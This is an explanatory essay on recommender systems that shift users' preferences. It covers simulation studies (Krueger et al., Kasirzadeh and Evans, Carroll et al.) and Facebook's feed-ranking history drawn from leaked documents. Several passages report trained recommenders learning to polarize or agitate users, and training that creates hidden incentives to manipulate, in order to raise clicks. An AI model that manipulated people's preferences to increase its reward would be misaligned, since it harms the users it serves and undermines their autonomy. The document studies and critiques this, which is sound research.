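In a simple example, a feed shows one item a day. A calm user clicks item A with probability 0.30 and item B with probability 0.25. Each showing of B has a 10% chance of leaving a calm user permanently agitated. An agitated user clicks B with probability 0.50. For a user who starts calm, always showing A yields an average of $0.3n$ clicks over $n$ days, and always showing B yields $0.5n - 2.5\,(1-0.9^n)$.

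| Days | Clicks, always A | Clicks, always B | Users agitated by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 41% |
| 6 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 47% |
| 30 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 96% |

A myopic system shows A every day and the user stays calm. A system that must commit to one item chooses B once its horizon reaches six days. A system that can tell when a user has become agitated, and can return to A if B hasn't worked, has reason to try B once its horizon reaches four days.

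With these numbers, people are very easy to change. If the chance of agitation is 0.1% per showing instead of 10%, always showing B comes out ahead in total clicks only after about 15 months. In the first month it loses 1.4 clicks per user, which any A/B test would detect. The tests at Pinterest and Kuaishou described earlier ran for between one week and two months, so a company that selected its rankers by such tests would reject B. The critics' objection is therefore strong when applied to slow changes in people, which don't increase total clicks within the periods over which companies usually measure.

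Noise by itself is a weaker objection. Chance alone makes the number of clicks on A in a month vary by about 2.5 from person to person, which can hide a trick's effect on one person. But with a million users in each group, a company could reliably detect an average difference of 0.01 clicks.

Now suppose a calm user clicks B with probability 0.31 instead of 0.25, and the chance of agitation is again 10%. A myopic system shows B from the first day, because 0.31 is more than 0.30, and keeps showing it. After 30 days 96% of users are agitated, the same as under the planner. Making a system myopic therefore doesn't protect users when the item that changes them is also the best choice today.

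Even at the original rate of 0.25, a myopic system can produce the same result. Most recommenders occasionally show items that aren't predicted to do well, to collect data on them. If the system shows item B to calm users on a random 5% of days, 14% of users will be agitated after a month and 84% after a year. Once a user is agitated, B is more likely to get the next click, so the system shows it every day.

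### Myopic training that acts as if it planned ahead

Krueger and colleagues found that it is hard to make a system reliably myopic. One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent averages 0 per round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects, but a truly myopic agent should defect because it considers only the current round's reward.

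Agents with ordinary myopic training almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer process that trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The agents then often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, because the outer process had selected agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

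Cooperation also emerged without an outer process. The researchers tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward to expect from each action, and set it to ignore all later rewards. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it seldom changed its behaviour, most of its data on cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, which pay 0, and most of its data on defecting came from rounds that followed defection, which pay −0.5. Its estimated reward for cooperating was therefore about as high as for defecting, or higher.

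The same mistake could easily happen in the two-item feed. Suppose a company shows half its users only A for 30 days and the other half only B. The click rate in its log is 30% for A and 42% for B, because most users in the B group became agitated during that time. If the log doesn't record who is agitated, a myopic ranker trained on it to maximize only the next click will show B to a new, calm user, as the planner would, even though that user is more likely to click A.

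Krueger and his co-authors propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates agents among copies of the environment so that each agent's investment benefits whichever agent comes next. A company might do this by regularly reassigning users among competing rankers. In the simple tests, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, except in some small populations with very frequent replacement.

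It did not work well in their simulated news service, where showing an article to one type of user always makes that type more interested in similar articles, and users who like what they see visit more often. The researchers trained recommenders to predict which article a user would click, with and without the outer process. The outer process made accuracy improve faster and users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user.

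This is close to Russell's claim, because these recommenders were scored on prediction and did better once their users had become predictable. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, the outer process produced less shift than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. If the pattern holds more widely, finding that a weak system doesn't change its users is little evidence that a stronger one trained the same way won't.

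### A recommender that learns to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a long-horizon system would learn to manipulate simulated users. Under their definition, a system exploits "user tampering" if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The definition compares two trained systems, so it can apply to software that has no concept of manipulation.

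Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its reward is the number of clicks. Its only inputs are how often it has recommended each source and how often the user clicked. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. The simulation also assumes, based on research on social media users, that an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

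The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles to infer their preferences. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. For the remaining half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used much the same strategy on users whose starting preferences had not appeared in training. Centrists don't polarize in this simulation, and the recommender showed them what they liked.

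A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. For a strong left user, each right-wing article loses about 0.3 clicks, so eight lose 2.4. If those eight raise the user's click rate to the maximum, each of the last 15 recommendations gains 0.35 clicks, or about 5.3 in total. A weaker effect on the user could easily turn this gain into a loss.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a crude comparison system, which recommends at random for the first ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned a similar number of clicks. They consider this more alarming, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a fairly harmless one was nearly as good. One could also conclude that manipulation brought little benefit, and that a small penalty would have outweighed it.

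The comparison can't settle this, because a system that recommends at random for ten steps also polarizes people, by showing each partisan about three articles from the other side. A better test, based on the paper's definition, is to train the same recommender on users who don't polarize and compare the clicks.

The experiment used plain Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy, unlike the neural-network version that companies would use. It is therefore a good test of whether the incentive exists, but it gives little evidence about whether a commercial system, with millions of items and much noisier users, would find that strategy.

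A master's thesis by Sparr (2022), *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, considers designers who deliberately reward a system for shifting political opinion. It explicitly does not claim that this happens now. Shah also distinguishes polarization as a side effect from tools built to persuade, and is confident that people could eventually build such tools if they tried.

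### Tastes that stay ahead of the estimate

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021, Harvard and Facebook) models a recommender that uses matrix factorization, the method that filled in Carla's missing rating earlier. The recommender gives item $x$ a score $s = u^\top x$, where $u$ is the list of numbers that represents the user, and predicts that the user will like the item with probability $\sigma(s)$. It chooses items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be chosen, and adjusts $u$ after each reaction. The model includes neither planning nor an outer process.

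The user's actual probability of liking the item is

$$\pi(x) = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\, r(s), \qquad r(s) = 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the user's sensitivity to influence and $\alpha$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the score is positive, the user likes the item a little more than the system predicted, and if it is negative, a little less. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a score of 0.5, the system predicts 62% and the true probability is 79%. The system raises its estimate to catch up, but at the higher score the user is ahead of it again.

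Kalimeris and his co-authors prove that, under a mild condition on the items, this process has only one resting point, where $u$ is zero and the user is equally likely to like or dislike everything. That point is unstable, and from any other start the length of the vector $u$ increases at every step. In simulations with 100,000 artificial items and with real film and song ratings, users drifted towards being certain to like or dislike items. Users who began with an affinity for a rare type of problematic content were shown more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the pool. The recommendations reached it through milder items that resembled it.

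The proof does not establish how fast any of this happens, and the paper leaves the rate as an open question. At a score of 2, the system predicts 88.1% and the true probability is 88.6%, so the gap has almost closed and further growth would be slow.

A bigger problem is that the formula defines the user's taste in terms of the system's own estimate. If the system mistakenly gives garden films a positive score, the simulated user likes them even more than the system predicted. A real person who hates gardening would click less than predicted, and the estimate would fall. The model rules out this correction, so the lack of a stable resting point results more from the assumption about taste than from matrix factorization.

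They also ran a three-week test on Facebook's video recommendations, with 37,000 users in each group. All of them had a feed in which borderline nudity, which Facebook permits, averaged more than 25% of videos for a week. For one group, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. That group saw less of this content, with a difference that grew over time, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. (A summary for Facebook's research site by Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, gives the figure as 2%, without "up to".)

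The result is useful evidence that the old ranking showed these users more of something than was best even for engagement. It doesn't show that their tastes had changed, because a ranker that overestimated a fixed taste would produce the same result, and the test didn't measure preferences before or after.

### Penalizing induced shifts

In their 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues tried to build a long-horizon recommender that avoids changing users' preferences. They represented a preference as a direction on a circle and started every simulated user near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender gets more engagement from users who have moved there. Following a theory from economics, they assumed that users drift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy.

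The researchers trained some recommenders on engagement alone. For others they added two terms, so that the objective became

$$\mathbb E \sum_t \Big[\, x_t^\top u_t \;+\; x_t^\top u_0 \;+\; x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}} \Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks, $u_t$ is the user's preferences at that moment, $u_0$ is their preferences at the start, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is the preferences they would have developed under a recommender that picks at random. An item that appeals only to the changed user scores well on the first term but poorly on the other two. The last two terms therefore penalize moving people away from either baseline.

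| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| preferences under random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-horizon system earned the most engagement, 7.49, but its choices scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial preferences. The myopic system also shifted users' preferences, though less, so myopia was again only a partial remedy. The penalized long-horizon system did best on both baselines, ahead of the penalized myopic system. When the objective penalizes changing users' preferences, the ability to plan helps a system avoid changing them.

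The penalized system's advantage over the baselines is partly circular, because the researchers trained it on the same measures they used to judge it. It also earned 30% less engagement than the unpenalized system, a loss that Carroll and his co-authors describe as slight. A company that releases changes for gains of a third of a percent would not accept a 30% loss. But the loss is this large because the environment was designed to reward manipulation, and it might be much smaller on a real feed.

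Every baseline has a weakness. Using people's initial preferences, for example, penalizes every change, including one that comes from a good argument or from growing up. Krueger et al. distinguish a system with no incentive to change people from one with an incentive to keep them the same, and consider the first often preferable.

The random recommender is meant to account for natural change, but it also influences users, and how much depends on what is in the pool. In the two-item feed, a recommender that picks A or B at random would leave 79% of users agitated after 30 days, so a system that always shows B, which leaves 96% agitated, would appear to add only 17 percentage points. If B made up 1% of the pool, random choice would agitate 3% of users, and the same system would appear to add 93 points.

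### Which preferences should count

Whoever designs a penalty must decide whose judgement it protects, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine that decision in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard models of a trained system assume one fixed reward function, but their model uses a family of reward functions, $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$, so a person may judge the same action differently before and after the change.

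Their main example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates this exposure at −100 and never wants to see such content, even if he were to become a believer. If he did become one, he would rate it at +100 and always want to see it. No policy is best by both standards, and they call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

Long-horizon recommenders in effect add up each reaction as the person has it at the time:

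$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is what the system does. Converting Bob costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at every later one, so for any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him. The obvious alternative is to judge everything by the person's initial state of mind, and replace $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$. This protects the Bob of today. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when training begins, the best policy is to keep him a believer for good, a result the authors call reward lock-in. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences goes on encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would later have come to question.

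Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the same difficulty as an engineering problem. A feed that is rewarded according to an old model of the user gains no reward from manipulating him, but it also keeps withholding political news after he becomes interested in politics on his own.

The mathematics cannot identify which preference changes are illegitimate. A man who dislikes opera might sit through one difficult evening, come to love it, and be glad for the rest of his life. His rewards can be identical to Bob's in the conspiracy theory example, yet many people would call the influence on him good. The two cases differ in how the change came about and whether the new belief is true, neither of which appears in the rewards.

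Carroll and his co-authors compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each one either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and children with changing preferences without first solving this problem.

A recommender can't do nothing, since even a chronological feed exposes people to something. Someone therefore has to choose a baseline, and the natural choices give different results for the man who watches quarrels at night. His feed may be a failure by the preferences he had before he installed the app, but excellent by those he has at 11:30 p.m.

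### What the simulations take for granted

All these simulations depend on a rule for how people respond to what they see, and the rules conflict. In Krueger's news service, showing someone an article always makes them more interested in that kind of article. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, showing partisans an article from the other side makes them keener on their own side. If people followed Krueger's rule, the three-stage strategy would fail, because showing left-wing users right-wing articles would make them more interested in those articles. Neither model includes boredom, which would give a system a reason to vary what it shows.

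Krueger and his co-authors write that the shift in their environment occurs "by construction", and that the experiment tests only whether a training method increases it. Carroll and his co-authors chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and they say that not all real settings will be like this.

Whether a feed gains clicks by agitating users depends on how quickly they recover. In the two-item feed, agitation was permanent. Suppose instead that an agitated user has some chance of calming down each day. If that chance is 10%, half of the users who always see B are agitated in the long run, and B gets a click rate of 37.5%, compared with 30% for A. At 40%, a fifth are agitated and the two items tie. Above 40%, always showing B gets fewer clicks than always showing A over any horizon. The recovery rate can't be found by computation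 alone and has to be measured in real users.

Carroll and his co-authors took a step towards learning how preferences change instead of assuming a rule. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how preferences would change under a recommender that hadn't been deployed. The predictions ranked the penalized and unpenalized systems correctly, but made the harmful, unpenalized system look better than it was. Its predicted total on the three measures was 8.91, and its true total was 6.33.

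The researchers could measure that error only because they had written the users' preferences themselves. With real people, a company could check whether such a network predicts clicks, but it would have no record of their true preferences to compare the network's estimates with. It would also need data from many different recommenders or, preferably, from experiments that randomly assign people to feeds.

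## Facebook's news feed: the company's records and its own tests

Facebook has changed the formula behind its news feed many times, usually after testing each change on randomly chosen users. Some of the results became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave more than a thousand internal documents to American regulators and Congress.

### From likes to time spent

In 2010 Facebook ranked posts in the feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which Arvind Narayanan describes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A post ranked higher if it was recent, if the user often interacted with its author, and if it was of a type that Facebook's engineers considered engaging, such as a photo. The engineers set the values for these factors by hand. Machine learning later replaced most of those values with predictions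 of whether a particular user would react to a particular post.

By 2015 Facebook knew that likes, comments and shares missed much of what people valued. *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (Yu and Tas, 2015) explained that a post could matter to people who didn't like, comment on or share it, so the ranking would also consider how long they spent on it. Facebook's *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos* (2015) gave the example of a charity's video that someone is glad to have seen but doesn't feel like sharing.

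Facebook also paid people to rate posts and explain their ratings. Will Oremus reported in Slate in 2016 that this feed quality panel had started two years earlier with several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee. He also reported that staff, who had taken hiding a post as a strong sign of dislike, had learned that about 5% of users did 85% of the hiding. Some of these users hid almost all the posts they saw, even ones they had liked, to mark them as read.

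At the end of 2015, Facebook began using surveys to counter hoaxes. If many people said they preferred other posts to a particular viral one, the company would rank that post lower, according to its *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015). Facebook did not boost viral posts that people preferred.

### The 2018 objective

The largest change came in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the ranking would favour posts likely to start conversations and put friends and family ahead of publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing is worse for well-being than interacting with people. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

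Facebook also had a commercial reason, according to internal documents. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. An employee gave both reasons in a training video, saying that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them.

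The new objective was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had little more than a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments in which some posts had received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting such feedback.

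The value of a comment therefore came partly from its effect on the person who received it. That is a sensible way to value a friend's reply to a holiday photo, but it gives little indication of whether someone who leaves a furious comment under a news story has gained anything from reading the story. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, raised a related objection when she told CNN that the document mentions no survey about the content of the posts or comments.

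The final scale for the first half of 2018 gave 1 point for a like and 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text. A comment, message or reshare earned 30 if it contained at least five different words or a picture. CNN reports 15 points for accepting an invitation, while the Journal reports 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that emoji reactions had been worth five likes since 2017. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook took these reactions as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression.

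Facebook used these points to measure how well the feed was doing. To order a feed, the software has to predict them, and Narayanan reconstructs the value formula from the leaked documents roughly as

$$\text{score} = c \sum_i w_i\, P(\text{interaction}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the number of points for an interaction and $c$ is the closeness multiplier. The following example uses invented probabilities and takes the multiplier for a friend as 1.

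| | Friend's holiday photo | Stranger's post on gun laws |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of a substantial comment | 0.3% | 4% |
| Closeness multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score if a comment earns 1 point, like a like | 0.253 | 0.078 |
| Score if a comment earns 30 points | 0.340 | 0.426 |

If comments and likes are worth the same, the photo scores three times as high as the post on gun laws. With the 2018 weights, the gun post comes first, although its author is a stranger and the multiplier removes 70% of its score. The gun post overtakes the photo once a comment is worth about 20 points. Facebook meant the multiplier to favour friends, but in this example the weight on comments more than cancels it.

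A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares. She also said that Facebook had tested three strengths of the new scale on some users before launch. Both statements can be true even if the weights greatly changed what people saw, because new weights can reverse the order of two posts while the formula uses the same signals.

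### Smaller weights for anger, and more video

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and generally raised the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. An internal note from 2019, however, lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that improved in 2018, perhaps because this is a narrower measure than time on the platform. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said that their feeds had got worse.

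Staff then spent two years arguing about the weights. A company study in November 2019 found that angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions were more frequent on political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts than on other political and health posts. Facebook had cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points by 2020, and reduced it to zero that autumn. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* reports that "love" and "sad" then counted as two likes. Staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public, according to a planning document quoted by Metz. Company data scientists later found that after the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were as active as before.

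In the example above, setting the weight of anger to zero would change little. If all the reactions to the gun post were angry and all those to the photo were "love", the gun post would still come first, with a score of 0.366 against 0.310. Facebook had also lowered the weight of reshares from 30 to 1.5 in 2020, but it left the weight of comments far above everything else. Narayanan thinks divisive posts that provoke comments probably did even better as a result, though no published document confirms this.

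Meanwhile Facebook was moving away from friends' posts. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and that more recommended video could make up the loss. By the end of September Facebook was using a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer effective at raising the number of sessions, and that better ranking of public content would do more.

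Zuckerberg told investors in July 2022 that about 15% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds was recommended from accounts they didn't follow, and that he expected this share to more than double by the end of 2023. At its 2025 antitrust trial, Meta said that people spent 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' posts, down from 22% two years earlier. The company had once said it would put friends first even if people spent less time on Facebook, but within a few years it had largely reversed that policy. To rank videos, it now surveys people about their interests instead of their relationships.

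### What happened when Facebook turned the ranking off

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher turned off almost all of the ranking for 0.05% of users, probably about a million people. After ten days their time on Facebook was down 3%, and the interactions that MSI counts were down about 20%. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who reported that people hid 50% more posts, saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, and spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting. They scrolled past more advertisements as a result, so Facebook earned more from them.

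People can scroll more yet spend less time overall, since those who find little to read move quickly past a lot of posts and may then close the app. Techdirt's author argued from the extra revenue that a company interested only in money would have abandoned ranking, but he conceded that annoyed users might leave later and the company would then lose the revenue. Time spent was still falling when the researcher wrote up the result, and the three-month academic tests of 2020 found a much larger drop.

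Facebook had just begun to rank its feed by MSI, so a feed in any other order would be expected to score lower on it. The rise in hidden posts is a clearer sign of displeasure, although some people hide posts to mark them as read, and they would also hide more if they scrolled past more. The researcher also kept several rules in the test feed, including those that spread out similar posts and those that demote harmful ones, so it wasn't purely chronological.

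The users in the test were also still on a platform that years of ranking had shaped. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023), a former employee of an unnamed social media company describes a similar internal test and argues that pages can post large amounts of mediocre material without penalty as long as an algorithm picks out the best of it. If the company switches the algorithm off for a few users, they get all of it. Much of that material would probably not exist if nobody had ever ranked the feed.

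A Facebook employee applied the same reasoning to friendships in a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote at length in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee argued that in a chronological feed, accepting a dull acquaintance's friend request means seeing his posts every day. A good ranking hides those posts, so people have no reason to refuse the request, and they collect friends they don't care about. They then share less about their lives with this larger audience. The employee still concluded that ranking was "probably" good, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the argument is right, a test that turns ranking off for a few weeks exaggerates its benefit, because the people without ranking still have the friends they accepted when it hid those friends' posts.

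### Tests on reshares and on what is bad for the world

Part of the 2018 formula depended on people other than the reader. "Downstream MSI" raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. The feed could therefore show a woman a post she was unlikely to enjoy, because her cousins were likely to argue about it if she reshared it. Ranking posts only by her own preferences, however accurately measured, would not have led to that choice.

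Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it. In a memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, she recorded Zuckerberg's answer: "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests of a similar change for political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company now thought the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics.

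Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan, proposed a month-long test of three treatments in countries at risk of violence, excluding the United States. It had a control group of 1% and a further 3% split between the treatments. The first would slow posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares, the second would demote posts that had already been reshared at least twice, and the third would remove the downstream boost for all topics. Staff would measure inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and sessions. They preferred these treatments partly because none requires anyone to judge an individual post. The plan refers to earlier evidence that each treatment works, but it contains no results of its own.

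Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model to predict their answers. Posts with a wide reach were more likely to be "bad for the world". According to Narayanan, the first version of the model suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker version.

Unlike in Meta's published survey tests, following the survey answers here reduced visits, and the company accepted only part of that loss. Some of the lost visits may have come from people who missed what the model had removed, since a person can believe that a post is bad for the world and still want to read it. The result therefore isn't quite a case of engagement winning over users' preferences.

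### Publishers and parties change what they post

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are ...". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while news videos and articles about animals and self-care had trouble spreading. He wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

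Facebook's researchers took the complaint seriously. In November 2018 one of them examined BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and found that posts with more negative comments drew more clicks. The researcher warned in a memo that some publishers would take advantage of this.

Political parties described the same pressure. Researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts went from half positive and half negative before the change to 80% negative after it. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. If so, the feed influenced politics by changing parties' positions, which it could do without persuading voters.

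These accounts come from people with an interest in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that campaigns negatively may want to blame an algorithm. The practice also predates 2018. Nieman Lab mentions a 2017 report on how skilled highly political publishers already were at provoking anger. The Journal also cites a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the period began in autumn 2017, before the new ranking existed, with the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of the rise. The complaints are still credible because they came from several countries and matched the published incentive, and because Facebook's own data scientists accepted them. However, a count of each party's posts before and after January 2018 would be much stronger evidence than an estimate from the party's staff.

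Facebook conceded part of this in its replies. Backstrom said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent, and that a team works on limiting the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change isn't the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but it doesn't address the narrower claim in the internal memos, that the new formula rewarded outrage and that publishers had noticed.

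### Two experiments on influence

Facebook's researchers have also published tests of direct influence. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes one from the 2010 American congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a message at the top of the feed encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked "I Voted". About 600,000 saw the message without the pictures, and a similar number saw no message.

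The researchers matched over six million of these users to public voting records. People who saw the message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message, with a margin of error of about 0.33. The message without faces had no detectable effect. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 among the friends of people who saw it. The second estimate depends on more assumptions, since the friends weren't assigned separately.

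For one week in January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users (*Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*, 2014). When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. These effects were small, at most 0.02 standard deviations, and people may partly have been matching the tone around them without feeling any different. The study caused an outcry because the users hadn't knowingly agreed to take part.

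Both experiments show that Facebook could influence each person slightly by changing what they saw. At Facebook's size, a slight effect can still matter, as the estimate of 340,000 votes suggests. But staff designed the message and the filter by hand, and neither learned from people's responses, so the experiments don't show whether a trained system would find stronger interventions.

### A notification system that planned ahead

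Facebook did use reinforcement learning elsewhere. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe a system that decided whether to send certain notifications to people's phones. The previous system predicted whether someone would click on a notification and whether it would lead to a meaningful interaction. The new one estimated the value of each of two actions, sending and dropping, over a longer period:

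$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here $s$ describes the person and the notification, $a$ is the action, and $s'$ is the next situation. The immediate reward, $r$, rises with the person's interactions and activity on Facebook and includes a penalty for each notification sent. The number $\gamma$, which is below 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

Unlike a system that predicts clicks, this one compares the two values. Suppose a man opens Facebook every evening, with or without a notification. He may well click on one, but his activity would be worth 10 points either way, so after the penalty the system drops the notification. If a woman seldom visits, her activity might be worth 3 points with a notification and 1 without, so the system sends it even though she is less likely to click. Gauci and his co-authors report that the new method significantly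 improved activity and meaningful interactions.

This long-horizon system ran on a real platform and had the same incentive to change people as the simulated systems. Its success doesn't show that it changed them, because sending fewer useless notifications and choosing better moments would raise the long-run total even if nobody's habits or wishes changed. To check, Facebook could have used the test for induced preference shifts described earlier, with the old notification method in place of the plain feed.

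Narayanan mentions a Facebook test in which sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. This is separate evidence that notifications do change people, and in a direction that would discourage manipulation. A system optimized for engagement over a few weeks would have learned to send too many, while one optimized over a year, with the data to learn from, would have learned to send fewer.

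### What the leaks leave out

Staff decisions about the objective are the best documented cause of change in Facebook's feed, and their effects can be very large. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares 40 news organizations with 21 other pages. Reactions to the news pages fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the others rose. The researchers found no matching decline in the supply of news, the number of users or public interest. When Facebook relaxed its policy in 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality sources. Because the fall followed a policy and reversed when the policy was relaxed, it is hard to attribute to a model's gradual learning or to drift in users' tastes.

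The evidence that publishers and parties adapted is weaker and comes mostly from their own testimony. The leaked documents offer very little evidence on the other two causes, better prediction and changed users. One employee commented that the feed had polarized their mother, which may be true but can't be checked.

That gap may partly reflect who chose the documents. Haugen had worked on Civic Integrity, a team concerned with harm, whose files naturally contain more about misinformation than about the accuracy of the ranking model. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues explain in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* that outside experts reviewed and redacted the papers before Gizmodo published them in batches. Two of the five notes in a series explaining the MSI metric are missing because they contained sensitive information. Many of the papers are proposals or one employee's opinion, and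 readers usually can't see how many similar tests came out the other way. Leaks like these can show that someone at Facebook knew of a problem on a certain date, but they are much less reliable for judging how common or large the problem was.

The company's formal statements don't supply the missing information. When a senator asked in 2021 for a list of the metrics used to set its product teams' goals, Facebook (2021) began its answer by saying that the process aims at "building the best app over the long term".

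None of the leaked documents discussed here measures whether the feed became more persuasive as its models trained on more data. Time spent fell by 3% in the 2018 test without ranking and by about 20% in the 2020 one, but these figures are hard to compare because the first is from the tenth day, the second is a three-month average, and the two tests replaced the ranking with different feeds. The voting experiment comes closer to a repeated measurement. Researchers ran a version of it again in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in turnout. People still wrote the message, though, and a presidential election brings out many voters who need no reminder, so a difference between the two years would reveal little about Facebook's power.

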